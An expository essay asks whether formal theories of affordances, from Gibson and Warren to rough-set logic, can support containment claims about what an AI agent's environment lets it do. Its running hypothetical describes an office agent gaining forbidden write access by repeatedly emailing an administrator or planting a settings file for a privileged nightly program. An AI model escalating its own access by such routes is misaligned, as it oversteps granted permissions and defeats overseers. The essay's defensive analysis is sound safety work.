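# Can affordance theory formalize what an AI agent's environment offers it?

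## Affordances, abilities and action spaces

An affordance is a possibility for action that an environment offers a particular agent, given what that agent can do. A staircase affords climbing to most adults but not to a crawling infant. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun for his theory of perception, which he called ecological because it starts from animals in their surroundings. Designers, roboticists and philosophers later adopted the word, and writers on AI safety now use it for the actions that a deployed system's surroundings allow.

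An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts as well as answers, for example by opening files, running code or sending messages. People who deploy an agent want to know what it could do in its environment, which depends on both the agent and the environment. An agent's ability, which ecological psychologists also call its "effectivity", is what the agent contributes to making an afforded action possible. An action space is the set of actions that a modeller specifies as available to the agent. Most of the difficulty in formalizing affordances arises because they exist whether or not anyone has specified them in a model.

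### Gibson's definition

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, Gibson defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes", whether that helps or harms the animal. The brink of a cliff, for example, affords both walking along it and falling off it.

His leading example is a surface that can hold an animal up, which must be nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but what counts as large enough depends on the animal's size, and what counts as rigid enough depends on its weight. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. A seat is a supporting surface at knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a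 ten-inch cube. The same object can therefore have an affordance for one animal and not for another.

Gibson held that affordances exist outside the animal's mind, whatever its current needs. He developed the idea partly in opposition to the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, who held that a postbox has its "demand character" only for someone who needs to post a letter. Gibson answered that a postbox affords letter-mailing to any letter-writing human in a community with a postal system, whether or not they have a letter to post. He wrote that the affordance is "always there to be perceived", although needs affect what people attend to.

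The postbox also shows that the environment includes institutions, because the box would afford no mailing without people to collect and sort the letters. The environment includes other people too, and Gibson thought they provide the richest affordances of all, because they respond to what others do: "Behavior affords behavior." An AI agent in an office gets much of its work done by writing to people, so its situation is closer to this case than to the pond.

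Ecological psychologists still dispute what kind of property an affordance is. Measurement did not have to wait for them to agree.

### A measured affordance

In 1984 the psychologist William Warren published experiments on stair climbing that remain the model case. He showed steps of different heights to a short group and a tall group and asked whether they could climb each one. As *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* recounts, the tall participants judged higher steps climbable. Warren defined each group's critical riser height (the riser is the vertical face of a step) as the height that people judged climbable on half of its presentations. In both groups, this height was about 0.88 times leg length, a figure that Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2009) also give in *The affordance of barrier crossing in young children exhibits dynamic, not geometric, similarity*.

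The ratio came with a mechanical explanation. Write *L* for the length of the whole leg, *L*₁ for the upper leg and *L*₂ for the lower leg. Warren's model puts the critical riser height at

*R*c = *L* + *L*₁ − *L*₂.

Someone standing on one leg has their hip at height *L*. Raising the other thigh puts that knee at most the thigh's length, *L*₁, above the hip, and the lower leg hangs down *L*₂ from the knee, so the highest step the foot can reach is *L* + *L*₁ − *L*₂. If the two segments make up the whole leg, this height is twice the length of the thigh, and a limit of 0.88 of leg length corresponds to a thigh that is 44% of the leg. The limit is then about 70 centimetres for a person with 80-centimetre legs and about 84 for a person with 95-centimetre legs, so a 77-centimetre riser affords climbing only to the person with longer legs.

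Warren also looked for the most comfortable step. Measurements of energy use and tests of visual preference both gave a riser height of about a quarter of leg length, or 20 centimetres for the shorter person here.

According to *Perception of Affordance during Short-Term Exposure to Weightlessness in Parabolic Flight*, his participants' judgments matched the climbing ability that the biomechanical model calculated. The model represented the agent's side of the affordance well only for people whose legs work alike. Snapp-Childs and Bingham review later studies in which older adults both perceived and achieved a lower climbing limit than their leg length predicts, because leg strength and hip flexibility limited them instead. In infants, experience of moving about predicts success at crossing barriers better than body measurements do.

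Their own experiment adds reliability to the list. Eleven four-year-olds, eleven six-year-olds and ten adults stepped over or onto low barriers scaled to each person's legs. If leg length alone determined clearance, everyone would have cleared the barriers by the same proportion of it. The four-year-olds lifted their toes higher than the adults did, and their steps varied more. Across the participants, clearance rose by roughly two units for every unit of variability, though the fit was good for a gap in the walkway and poor for a foam obstacle. Young children need a wider margin because they place their feet less reliably, so even the ability to take a step can't be described by a single number.

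Researchers also differ on where to draw the boundary of what someone "can" do. Warren puts it at the height at which half the judgments are yes, but others have drawn it elsewhere, and Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that formal definitions of the critical point vary so much that they muddle comparisons between studies. The choice of boundary matters more for an AI agent than for stairs. Using a threshold of one half could be a serious mistake, because an agent that manages a forbidden act one time in ten can do it for all practical purposes.

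### Hidden and false affordances

If an affordance does not depend on anyone noticing it, people's judgments about it can be wrong, and experimenters can cause such errors deliberately. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, describes a study in which people judged whether they could walk through gaps without turning their shoulders. Small and large participants both set the limit at 1.16 times their shoulder width. The experimenters then secretly raised the floor around the gap. People can gauge an opening's width against their own eye height above the ground, so the raised floor made a given gap look wider than it was. Participants now accepted narrower gaps, although neither the gaps nor their shoulders had changed.

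In *Technology Affordances*, Gaver (1991) turned this separation into a classification for designers of computer interfaces. It sorts cases by whether an action is possible and, separately, by whether any available information suggests that it is.

| | The action is possible | The action is not possible |
|---|---|---|
| Information suggests it | Perceptible affordance | False affordance |
| No information suggests it | Hidden affordance | Correct rejection |

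A pit covered with brush affords falling, but the brush hides the affordance. A vertical handle makes a door look as if it can be pulled open, even when the door is locked. Gibson had already collected cases of both kinds. Infants refused to crawl onto a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop, although the glass would have held them. Adults walk into closed glass doors.

Many designers use "affordance" only for the perceptible kind. That suits someone designing a button, but it is a bad choice for anyone asking what an AI agent might do, because the hidden affordances are the ones that cause surprises. An agent can discover hidden affordances by acting on the ones it perceives. Gaver gives the example of a pivoting door handle whose look suggests only grasping. A hand that grasps it and happens to press down feels it turn, and once it has turned, pulling comes naturally. He calls these sequential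 affordances.

### States, actions and policies

Computer scientists usually describe an agent's possibilities with a Markov decision process, or MDP, which is a model of an agent made of four parts:

- a set *S* of states, the situations the world can be in;
- a set *A* of actions, which is the action space;
- transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that the world moves to state *s*′ when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*;
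- rewards *R*, numbers that score how well things are going.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and reward, is largely the study of how to find policies that collect a lot of reward.

The name "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. For example, if a colleague is warier today because they remember yesterday's email, the state must include that memory.

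An MDP gives a precise meaning to what an agent "cannot" do. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it from the agent's starting state with a probability above zero. If no state in a forbidden set *F* is reachable, no policy can ever take the agent into *F*. The proof does not require knowing the agent's goals or how it reasons, which makes this kind of argument attractive for safety.

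But the modeller decides which actions go into *A*, and the mathematics provides no way to check whether that list is complete. The same is true of *P*. This hardly matters for a board game like chess, where the rules fix the legal moves and what each one does, but it matters for an agent working in an office, where no such rules exist.

### The office agent

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that can read the files in a shared folder, write files in a folder of its own, and email colleagues. The company wants to rule out the agent gaining write access to the shared folder.

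The simplest MDP for this has a state that records whether the agent has write access, and an action space of three actions: read, write and email. Reading a file, saving a file in one's own folder and sending an email do not change anyone's access. The probability of moving from "no access" to "access" is therefore zero for every action, and the forbidden outcome is unreachable.

Now suppose there is an administrator who can grant access and who approves one polite request in fifty, independently of the others. The action space has not changed, but each emailed request now has a 2% chance of producing the forbidden outcome, and an agent that sends fifty requests has about a 64% chance of getting access. Or suppose the administrator always refuses, but a maintenance program runs every night with administrator rights and carries out any instructions it finds in a settings file in each user's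 folder. The agent can write such a file, so it can bring about the outcome the company wanted to rule out by taking one permitted action and waiting for the program to run.

These three models have the same three actions but yield three different answers, so the action space is a poor guide to what the office affords the agent. A modeller can also get the action space wrong, for instance by omitting a command for changing folder permissions that the email tool accepts.

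Gaver's table applies here with one amendment, because there are two observers, the company's staff and the agent, and they may not see the same things in the office. A "share" button that only produces an error message is a harmless false affordance for the agent. The worst case is an affordance that the agent can perceive and its overseers cannot. For example, the nightly program may be hidden from the staff who approved the agent's permissions, while the agent can read exactly how it works in a document in the shared folder.

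### Three requirements

A formal account of affordances has to meet three requirements if it is to help with an agent like this one.

A formal account of what an environment offers an agent has to depend on both. A list of the agent's tools leaves out the administrator and the nightly program, and a list of the office's access settings doesn't show whether this agent can write a persuasive email or a working settings file. Warren's ratio includes both sides by dividing the height of the stair riser by the climber's leg length.

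A formal account of affordances has to support claims that something cannot be done. The company needs to establish a containment claim, which means showing that no action open to the agent leads to any outcome in a stated forbidden set. This is much harder to establish than its opposite, which one successful attempt would prove, because an untried action might succeed however many others have failed. Even Warren's result supports such a claim less than it appears to, because his participants were judging whether they could climb the steps in the normal way, on two feet. A riser at 0.95 of leg length is too high for that, but most healthy adults would get up it by using their hands. Showing that an agent cannot do something in one way therefore does little to establish containment if the agent is free to find another way.

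An account of affordances should also include a rule for working out how they change when the agent or its environment changes. Companies replace the language model inside an agent, connect new tools, hire new administrators and rewrite maintenance programs, and any of these can create or remove an affordance. Warren's ratio provides such a rule within its limits, because the verdict can be recalculated from a new leg length or riser height. An MDP as it stands does not. If the company installs a more persuasive model, the figure of one request in fifty is out of date, but the transition probabilities don't show how much of that figure was due to the agent and how much to the administrator, so someone has to estimate it again.

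## How ecological psychologists define an affordance formally

Warren's ratio covers one action by one kind of animal. Gibson left no general formula, and after his death several ecological psychologists tried to write one. Lenarcic (2011), in *Formalizing Affordances in Situation Theory*, reviewed their definitions in the original notation and found that their only common point is that an affordance involves both the animal and its environment. Each definition therefore meets the first requirement, at least as written. The definitions differ on what an affordance belongs to, which affects what someone checking an AI agent has to measure and what they can conclude when the agent tries something and fails.

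### A disposition of the environment

In 1992 Michael Turvey proposed that an affordance is a disposition, a property that shows only in the right circumstances. A window pane is always fragile, but its fragility shows only when something hits it. On Turvey's view, stairs are climbable in the same way, and this shows only when a climber uses them.

His definition starts with a thing *X* that has a property *p* and an animal *Z* that has a property *q*. Joining them makes a system, *W* = *j*(*X*, *Z*). Then *p* is an affordance of *X*, and *q* is the matching effectivity of *Z*, if and only if there is some property *r* such that:

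- *W* has *r*;
- *W* has neither *p* nor *q*;
- neither *X* nor *Z* has *r* alone.

For stairs, *p* is being climbable, *q* is being able to climb, and *r* is the climbing itself, which needs both the person and the stairs. The second condition holds because the person and the staircase together can neither climb nor be climbed. In the office, *X* could be the nightly maintenance program, and *p* could be carrying out any instructions it finds in a settings file. The agent's *q* is its ability to write a file that the program can read, and *r* is the change in access that follows when the program reads the file.

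To use Turvey's definition, one must measure *p* and *q* separately and know how *j*, which he called the juxtaposition function, combines them. For stairs, Warren's measurements and his mechanical model supplied all three. But the definition itself does not specify *j*, which Lenarcic considers a serious gap. In the office, *j* would have to cover when the program runs, which folders it searches and what else might change the file in the meantime. A fully specified *j* would satisfy the third requirement, because anyone could put in a new agent's *q* and work out the result.

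Critics concentrated on the requirement that a disposition show itself when its conditions hold. A fragile pane will break if someone hits it hard enough, but people often stand in front of climbable stairs without climbing them. Thomas Stoffregen, in *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003), called Turvey's reliance on dispositions problematic. The abstract of a reprint, *Affordances as properties of the animal-environment system* (2018), states that a disposition in suitable circumstances is actual and that an animal in a given situation has an unlimited number of actions available. These statements are hard to reconcile. Someone at the foot of the stairs could climb them, sit on them or walk away. If these were all dispositions in suitable circumstances, the person would be doing all of them at once.

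Lenarcic suggests that Turvey could reply by counting the animal's goals, and perhaps its starting to act, among the suitable circumstances. The stairs then go unclimbed because nobody has set out to climb them. This explains why actions that nobody attempts don't happen, but failed attempts are harder to explain. The administrator in the office refuses forty-nine polite requests in fifty. If "will grant access when asked" is a strict disposition, each refusal means that some condition was missing, and an investigator should keep looking for it, perhaps in the administrator's workload or the wording of the email. A defender could instead allow dispositions that show themselves only some of the time, as a radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying in the next hour. That fits the administrator better, but it means giving up the rule that a disposition must show itself when its conditions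 hold.

The strict reading does encourage a good habit in safety work. If the agent writes a settings file and nothing happens, the company should find out why before it concludes that the route is closed. The program that reads the file may have been switched off at the time.

### A property of the whole system

Stoffregen kept most of Turvey's symbols but applied the word "affordance" to a property of the thing and the animal together. In his definition, *p* is just a property of the thing and *q* is just a property of the animal, and they combine into a higher-order property *h*, which he wrote as *p*/*q*. This *h* is an affordance if the joined system has it and neither part has it alone. Warren's ratio fits this definition well, since a 60-centimetre riser and an 80-centimetre leg give an *h* of 0.75, which is below the limit of 0.88 and is not a property of either the riser or the leg.

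His definition also explains why people don't always climb stairs that they could climb. The affordance exists whether or not anyone intends to act on it. He wrote behaviour as the result of combining an affordance *h* with an intention *i* through a "psychological choice function" *m*(*h*, *i*), which he said he could not yet define.

On this view, nobody needs to measure *p* or *q* to find out about *h*. Stoffregen's evidence was a 1987 experiment by Leonard Mark in which people wore 10-centimetre blocks on their feet and judged the highest surface they could sit on. After twelve trials they judged it accurately, but they overestimated the blocks' height by about 30% and did not improve. So they had learned which surfaces they could sit on without learning how tall the blocks were. Similarly, the company could put its agent in a copy of the office and record what it manages to do, without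 a theory of the agent or the office.

But measuring only the whole system gives the company little basis for predicting what happens after a change. If it replaces the model inside the agent, it has to run the test again, unless it knows *p* and *q* separately and knows how to combine them. The stroke in Stoffregen's *p/q* suggests division, which works for two lengths. In *To afford or not to afford*, Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007) call the ratio "a crude simplification" of the relation, though they accept that it seemed sufficient for the actions in those experiments. Stoffregen also allowed *q* to include skills, beliefs and emotional states, and there is no known way to divide, for example, an administrator's caution by an agent's skill at writing emails.

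Alex Kirlik found a different weakness in 2004. The definition places no limits on *p* and *q*, so almost any pair of facts produces an affordance. Let *p* be the fact that a staircase came to the United States from a British cathedral in 1894, and let *q* be the fact that the climber had diphtheria as a baby. The person and the stairs together have a combined property that neither has alone, so it meets the definition, but it has nothing to do with whether the person can climb the stairs.

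Lenarcic proposes that the thing and the animal must come into contact in space and time, and that both properties must be simple enough to perceive directly. Neither restriction suits an office agent. The agent may never be near the administrator it emails, and requiring simple properties would exclude many of the hidden affordances that a company most needs to know about. A causal test would work better, in which a property counts only if changing it would change whether the action is possible. This test would keep the height of the riser and exclude the date of the shipment. The company could apply it by changing one setting at a time in a copy of the agent's environment and checking what the agent can still do.

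Even with that repair, the definition doesn't handle chance well. Stoffregen says that climbing is possible when *h* falls within a certain range, and a failed attempt does not change *h*. It is unclear what *h* would be for an administrator who approves one in fifty requests. If it is the success rate, the company has the same number it would have put into an MDP, and no better way of updating it.

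### A relation between a feature and an ability

Anthony Chemero's definition, also from 2003, makes an affordance a relation. He wrote it first as

Affords-φ(environment, organism),

where φ is a behaviour such as climbing, and then narrowed each side:

Affords-φ(feature, ability).

Chemero narrowed the organism's side of the definition to abilities as a criticism of experiments like Warren's. He argued that leg length had been standing in for ability, which is why the ratio fails for many older adults. In an experiment he ran with two colleagues, people watched a gap change and reported when they could or could no longer step across it. Lenarcic reports that people's perceived stepping ability affected their answers more than their actual step length did. This supports Chemero's point about body size. It also shows that a judgment about an affordance may reflect what someone believes about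 their ability, which is a reason for caution about asking a model what it can do.

Chemero treats abilities as functional properties rather than dispositions. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it pumps badly, and a good climber who trips on a step still has the ability to climb. This account handles failure much more easily than one based on strict dispositions. An agent that fails because the administrator refuses or a settings file is badly formatted may still have the ability to get access. But each failure is also less informative. To tell a failed attempt from a missing ability, someone has to repeat the attempt and decide what success rate counts, and Chemero's notation sets no threshold.

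*Chemero 2009 Chapter 7 Affordances etc* (2011), a blog post about a later version of this theory, argues that the dispositional account does not have the flaw Chemero finds in it, and that relations would not solve the problem anyway. The second objection has some merit for the office agent. "Affords-access(nightly program, file-writing)" can be true or false, but nothing in the formula determines which, so the relation needs a rule just as much as Turvey's *j* does.

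Chemero held that an affordance persists when no suitable animal is nearby, as long as some animal exists that could perceive it. The company can therefore ask what its office would afford a model it has not yet bought. Chemero also defined an animal's niche using sets. If *S* is the set of all possible situations, each ability *a*ᵢ picks out a subset *S*ᵢ in which the animal can exercise it, and the niche is the union of those subsets. The company could check whether a planned change would move the office into the subset for an ability it is worried about, but it would need a list of the agent's abilities and a way to find each subset.

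Programmers can supply both the environment's features and the agents' abilities when they build the world themselves. Papasimeon (2010), in *Modelling Agent-Environment Interaction in Multi-Agent Simulations with Affordances*, treated affordances as relations and computed them for software agents in military simulations. In one simulation, tanks play capture the flag, and the affordances include intercepting an enemy tank and seizing a flag. He compared designs in which the environment computes the affordances with designs in which the agent does. When a tank moves, a model like this can recalculate what each agent can do, so it meets the third requirement within the game. This is possible because the programmers wrote down the relevant features and abilities, which nobody has done for an office or a language model.

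### Affordances in situation theory

Situation theory is a branch of logic that represents information as facts holding in limited parts of the world, which it calls situations. It includes constraints, which are regular connections between kinds of situation: where there is smoke, there is fire. James Greeno proposed in 1994 that constraints could describe affordances. One of his examples has the form

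⟨⟨action by agent⟩⟩ ⇒ ⟨⟨good effects in situation⟩⟩.

The constraint is conditional, meaning that it holds only in some circumstances. Greeno uses "affordance" for the conditions in the environment that allow the action, and the animal contributes a matching ability. For example, the constraint "moving the legs in the climbing pattern leads to being upstairs" holds if the risers are low enough and the climber is strong enough.

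Greeno's definition is the most natural one for someone checking an agent, because it ties an affordance to the conditions under which an action has a certain result. Measuring an affordance means varying those conditions until the action no longer has that result. Such a failure is hard to interpret. Lenarcic objects that a skilled practitioner may act and get no good effect, and that everyone involved may share the same expectations and still see something different happen. Either the constraint linking the action to its result was false or one of its conditions was missing, and Greeno's formula does not show which. A company that knew all the conditions could recalculate the result after any change, but the formula doesn't supply them.

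Lenarcic's own account takes a different form. An affordance is a triple,

φ = ⟨⟨Φ, *s*, *i*⟩⟩,

where Φ is the name of an action, *s* is the smallest situation that allows it and *i* is an individual. For a man called Peter to sit on a chair, *s* might contain the facts that Peter is near the chair and that the chair will support him, but not the fact that his hair is brown. Any larger situation that contains *s* affords sitting too. In the office, *s* might say that the agent can write files in its own folder and that the nightly program carries out settings files.

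The rule about larger situations causes a problem when an added fact closes a route. Suppose an engineer adds a filter that makes the program reject any file that mentions permissions. The new situation still contains every fact in *s*, so the definition still counts the route as open. To avoid this, *s* has to include the facts that there is no such filter, that the disk is not full, that nobody deletes the file before nightfall, and so on without an obvious end. This is at least the safer kind of mistake, since an incomplete *s* makes the company report closed routes as open.

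Lenarcic also defines an "enacting function" *f*, which takes an environment *e* and one of its affordances φ and returns the resulting environment, *f*(*e*, φ) = *e*′. In his example, Peter has one match and two firecrackers that are too far apart to light together. Once he lights the red one, he can't light the blue one. The function therefore shows how an action can rule out later ones, and it could also show how an action makes later ones possible, as writing a file does in the office. However, although individuals can choose which affordance to enact, every affordance they enact succeeds. If the agent asks for access, *f* has to return one environment, so it can't represent an administrator who usually says no.

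Each individual in this system has two sets of action names. The first, *n*, is fixed and holds everything the individual is physically built to do. The second, *n*′, holds what it can do at present. For an eagle with a broken wing, "fly" stays in *n* but is missing from *n*′ until the wing heals. The distinction is useful, but the modeller has to fill in both sets by hand. If the company replaces its model, the formalism provides no way to determine which names to add, so the account does not meet the third requirement.

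### Definitions that go in a circle

Turvey defined affordances and effectivities in terms of each other, and Chemero did much the same with affordances and abilities. Computer scientists tend to be suspicious of circular definitions like these, but in a 2007 paper for roboticists, Chemero and Turvey argued that the circularity is a strength.

They compared their definitions with others by drawing each one as a hyperset. If someone opens an ordinary set, then opens any sets inside it, and continues in this way, they eventually reach members with nothing further to open. A hyperset can contain itself, either directly or through its members, so the process may never end. In a diagram with an arrow from each set to its members, this appears as a loop. The diagrams of Turvey's and Chemero's definitions have loops. The diagram for Şahin and colleagues, who wrote an affordance for robots as

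(effect, (entity, behaviour)),

has none. A robot that lifts a black can and then a blue one with its right hand can store the general result (lifted, (any can, lift-with-right-hand)), and each part makes sense separately.

Chemero and Turvey drew two conclusions from the loops. First, the animal and its environment form one complex system in which neither can be understood without the other, so equations that couple the two are the natural way to explain behaviour. Second, the animal does not need to represent its environment internally, which leaves room for Gibson's view that animals perceive affordances directly. They rejected Şahin and colleagues' claim to be following Gibson, because a robot that stores affordances as representations does not perceive them directly.

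They thought computers could still handle affordances defined this way. A computer can work out membership in a hyperset in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Search engines already index web pages that link to one another in circles. A roboticist can therefore use the Gibsonian definition to build a robot, but has to design the robot and its surroundings as one system.

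The argument about computers is sound, but the first conclusion does not follow from the definition being circular. A key and its lock are defined in terms of each other, yet a locksmith can still measure the key's teeth and the lock's pins separately and work out whether they fit. Whether the two sides can be separated in practice has to be settled by measurement, because a diagram of the definition cannot show it.

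Circular quantities can support predictions. A chess player's rating depends on results against opponents whose ratings depend on their own results, but after enough games the ratings predict the results of matches between players who have never met. Testing several agents on several administrators could similarly produce scores for the agents' persuasiveness and the administrators' caution. Trials with a few of those administrators would then be enough to predict how the others would respond to a new agent. This would satisfy the third requirement for one kind of affordance, provided that persuasion works roughly along a single scale. A single scale would not work if, for example, one administrator gave way to flattery and another to technical detail.

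A robot experiment also shows a simple way to record failure. Lenarcic reports that Şahin and colleagues had a robot try seven movements, from a sharp left turn to a sharp right, and stored each effect as 1 for success or 0 for failure. The robot learned to tell which gaps it could pass through, although it never stored its own width. These records show how often an attempt works, which Lenarcic's enacting function leaves out. But a wider robot would have to learn again, because the records don't separate the robot's width from the gap's.

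### What counts as a language model's ability

It is easy to say whose ability matters when someone climbs stairs, but in an agent built on a language model, the ability could belong to at least three parts. The weights are the numbers that training set inside the model. The prompt is the text the model receives, including the company's instructions and anything the agent has just read. The surrounding software runs the model repeatedly, passes its commands to tools such as email, and returns the results.

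All three affect what the agent can do. With the same weights and instructions, the agent is much more likely to get access if the software lets it send the administrator fifty requests instead of one. Similarly, a model that has never seen the format of the settings file will probably write a file that doesn't work, but it may write a working one if its prompt describes the format.

Turvey's definition can accommodate this if *Z* is the whole assembly and *q* is what the assembly can do. If *Z* is the weights alone, the prompt and the software count as part of the circumstances, and the weights are disposed to produce a working file when someone supplies the format. Both descriptions are legitimate, but very different tests seem sufficient under each. A test of the weights with an almost empty prompt would show no ability to write the file. But in the office, the agent can open the document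 that describes the format and so change its own prompt. Part of its ability therefore comes from the environment. This is the kind of loop Chemero and Turvey had in mind, and here it is present in how the agent works as well as in the definition.

Şahin and colleagues describe a study of street crossing which showed that a person's state of motion matters as well as the fixed dimensions of their body. An AI agent's prompt is like that state of motion because it can change from minute to minute while the model's weights stay the same.

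Stoffregen's definition applies easily to the whole assembly, because any property of the agent can count and the affordance belongs to the agent and office together. But it doesn't help determine how much of a success came from the weights and how much from the software, which the company needs to know when it replaces one of them.

Chemero's definition fits an AI model less well than it first appears to. He ties functional properties to an animal's evolutionary history, which gives a standard for judging when an ability has malfunctioned. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training, but training can produce abilities nobody selected for. A model may have learned to write configuration files because correct ones earned a reward, but nobody rewarded it for gaining access through a maintenance program. If only trained functions count as abilities, the definition leaves out the ones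 most likely to surprise the company. It would be safer to count anything the assembly can do reliably enough to matter, regardless of its history.

Lenarcic's pair of sets is hard to apply to an AI agent. The weights could determine *n*, everything the agent could ever do, and the current prompt and software could determine *n*′. A new tool would then add names to *n*′ and leave *n* unchanged. But nobody can determine the contents of *n* from the weights, and further training changes the weights, so *n* would no longer be fixed for the life of the individual.

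In 2002, A. J. Wells proposed a formal account that comes closer to how these agents store what they learn. Wells modelled an animal and its surroundings as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, in which a head with a fixed table of instructions reads and writes symbols on a tape. The head represents the animal and the tape represents the environment. An affordance pairs the head's current state with the symbol it reads, and the matching effectivity consists of the symbol it writes, its next state and its movement. Lenarcic objects that animals acquire new states as they learn, whereas the machine's table never changes. The objection is weaker for an agent with fixed weights that keeps notes in its own folder, because much of what it learns on the job is in those notes, which are part of the tape. If the company deletes the notes, the agent loses abilities even though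 the model is unchanged, and if the company copies them into a second agent's folder, that agent may quickly gain the same abilities.

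## A logic of affordances with incomplete information

Most definitions of affordances from ecological psychology can be applied only by someone who knows the relevant facts, and a company rarely knows all of them about its own office. For example, two copies of an agent may look the same in the company's records even though only one has a working settings file among its notes. Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a logic of affordances*, propose a theory that handles such gaps by putting a lower and an upper bound on an affordance. They want to provide tools for reasoning about affordances rather than settle what affordances are, and they take most of these tools from work on databases and incomplete descriptions.

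### Three tables and a relation

The theory starts with an information system, the computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak's term for a table with a row for each thing, a column for each property and at most one value in each cell. Unlike in a relational database, two different things can have identical rows, because their descriptions may be too coarse to distinguish them.

There are three such tables, for a set *A* of actors, a set *O* of objects and a set *E* of environments. An affordance φ is a set of triples taken from them:

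φ ⊆ *A* × *O* × *E*.

The triple (*a*, *o*, *e*) belongs to φ if the object *o* affords the action to the actor *a* in the environment *e*. Chemero's relation had two places, one for a feature and one for an ability. Separating the object from its environment suits an office, where the same maintenance program may run settings files on one server and reject them on another.

The main example is dunking a basketball. The tables list ten people, six balls and ten playgrounds, giving 600 triples. They record each person's height and agility, each ball's diameter and weight, and whether each playground is adapted for basketball, handball or soccer. One ball is about the size of a basketball but weighs 50 kilograms. Two of the people are 181 centimetres tall and have professional agility, yet only one of them can dunk. Gruszczyński and colleagues suggest that a hidden factor, such as a knee injury,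 explains the difference. The table doesn't record knee injuries, so the two players' rows are indistinguishable, and any formula based on height and agility would give the same answer for both.

### Operators for groups

Someone checking an office usually has a question about a group of agents or programs. For a set *X* of actors and a set *Y* of objects, the theory defines a possibility operator and a sufficiency operator, written here as Poss and Suff:

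- Poss(*X*, *Y*) is the set of environments *e* in which (*a*, *o*, *e*) is in φ for at least one *a* in *X* and one *o* in *Y*;
- Suff(*X*, *Y*) is the set of environments *e* in which (*a*, *o*, *e*) is in φ for every *a* in *X* and every *o* in *Y*.

If *X* is a set of dogs, *Y* a set of sticks and φ the affordance of fetching, Poss returns the environments where some dog can fetch some stick, while Suff returns those where every dog can fetch every stick. Corresponding operators return actors or objects instead of environments.

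Let φ be gaining write access to the shared folder and let *X* be the company's agents. The containment claim for an office *e* is that *e* is not in Poss(*X*, *O*). Showing that *e* is not in Suff(*X*, *O*) would be much easier but almost worthless, since one agent failing with one object is enough to show it.

A third operator, for necessity, gives the environments in which every triple in φ has its actor in *X* or its object in *Y*. Applying it once, with approved agents as *X* and approved routes as *Y*, would not enforce a rule that only approved agents gain access and only through approved routes, because an unapproved agent using an approved route would satisfy the "or". To enforce both halves of the rule, the company has to apply the operator twice, once with *Y* empty and once with *X* empty, and keep the environments that pass both times. Gruszczyński and colleagues paraphrase their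 own example of the operator as "only dogs can fetch sticks only", which is stronger than the formula, because a cat that fetched a stick would also satisfy the formula.

### Lower and upper approximations

To deal with hidden factors, the theory uses rough sets, another idea from Pawlak. Two actors are indiscernible if their rows are identical. Write [*a*] for the set of all actors with the same row as *a*, including *a*, and do the same for objects and environments. Then:

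- (*a*, *o*, *e*) is in the lower approximation of φ if every triple in [*a*] × [*o*] × [*e*] is in φ;
- (*a*, *o*, *e*) is in the upper approximation of φ if at least one triple in [*a*] × [*o*] × [*e*] is in φ.

The pair of approximations is a rough affordance. The lower one holds the cases that certainly afford the action, given only the descriptions, and the upper one adds the cases that possibly do. Since (*a*, *o*, *e*) is itself one of the triples in [*a*] × [*o*] × [*e*], it follows that

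lower(φ) ⊆ φ ⊆ upper(φ).

With a suitable ball and playground, both 181-centimetre players are in the upper approximation for dunking, but neither is in the lower one.

The same calculation works for the office. Suppose the company runs three agents there and keeps this table of them:

| | Language model | Can write files | Can submit forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Newer | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Newer | Yes | Yes |
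| Agent 3 | Older | No | No |

The office contains two relevant objects with different descriptions: the nightly maintenance program and a forgotten request form that grants write access to whoever submits it. Agent 1 has notes on the format of the settings file. Agent 2 does not, and the program ignores the files Agent 2 writes. The company's table has no column for notes.

| Agent and route | Can gain access (φ) | Lower approximation | Upper approximation |
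|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, nightly program | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent 2, nightly program | No | No | Yes |
| Agent 1, request form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2, request form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 3, nightly program | No | No | No |
| Agent 3, request form | No | No | No |

Agents 1 and 2 have identical rows. Only one of them can use the nightly program, so both are in the upper approximation for that route and neither is in the lower one. Both can use the form, so they are in the upper and lower approximations for that route. Agent 3 shares its row with no other agent and can use neither route, so it is in neither approximation. φ contains three of the six triples, the lower approximation two and the upper approximation four.

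The upper approximation is wrong about Agent 2 and the nightly program, but the mistake is useful. If someone copied Agent 1's notes into Agent 2's folder, Agent 2 could use the program too, and the company's verdict would already include that possibility.

The columns determine how cautious the bounds are. If the company added a column for knowledge of the file format, Agents 1 and 2 would have different rows, and both approximations would equal φ. If it deleted every column from the agents' table, all three agents would be indiscernible, so the upper approximation would contain all six triples and the lower one would contain none. Those bounds would still be correct, but they wouldn't rule out any triple.

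The theory also has operators that are rough in only one or two of the three places, which would suit an investigation. Suppose an investigator learns from a log that an agent running the newer model gained access through the nightly program. If the investigator is sure of the program and the office but not of the agent, both Agent 1 and Agent 2 have to be treated as suspects. Gruszczyński and colleagues give the example of a dog called Robin. Seeing a dog like Robin fetch a stick does not show that Robin fetched it. They prove that the operator that is rough in all three places gives the largest approximation, so it is the cautious choice for containment.

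The lower operator first reduces the chosen set of agents to the groups of indiscernible agents that lie wholly inside it. If the company asks about Agent 1 alone, no agents remain, because Agent 2 has the same row and is outside the set. The condition "every remaining agent can do this" is then vacuously true of every environment. Software that used this operator to certify an ability would have to check for an empty set first.

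### What the upper approximation leaves out

If a triple is outside the upper approximation, the action is impossible for that agent with that object in that environment, and for every other combination of listed items with the same descriptions. A containment claim built on the upper approximation therefore holds even if the listed items differ in ways their descriptions don't record. None of the definitions from ecological psychology offers this assurance.

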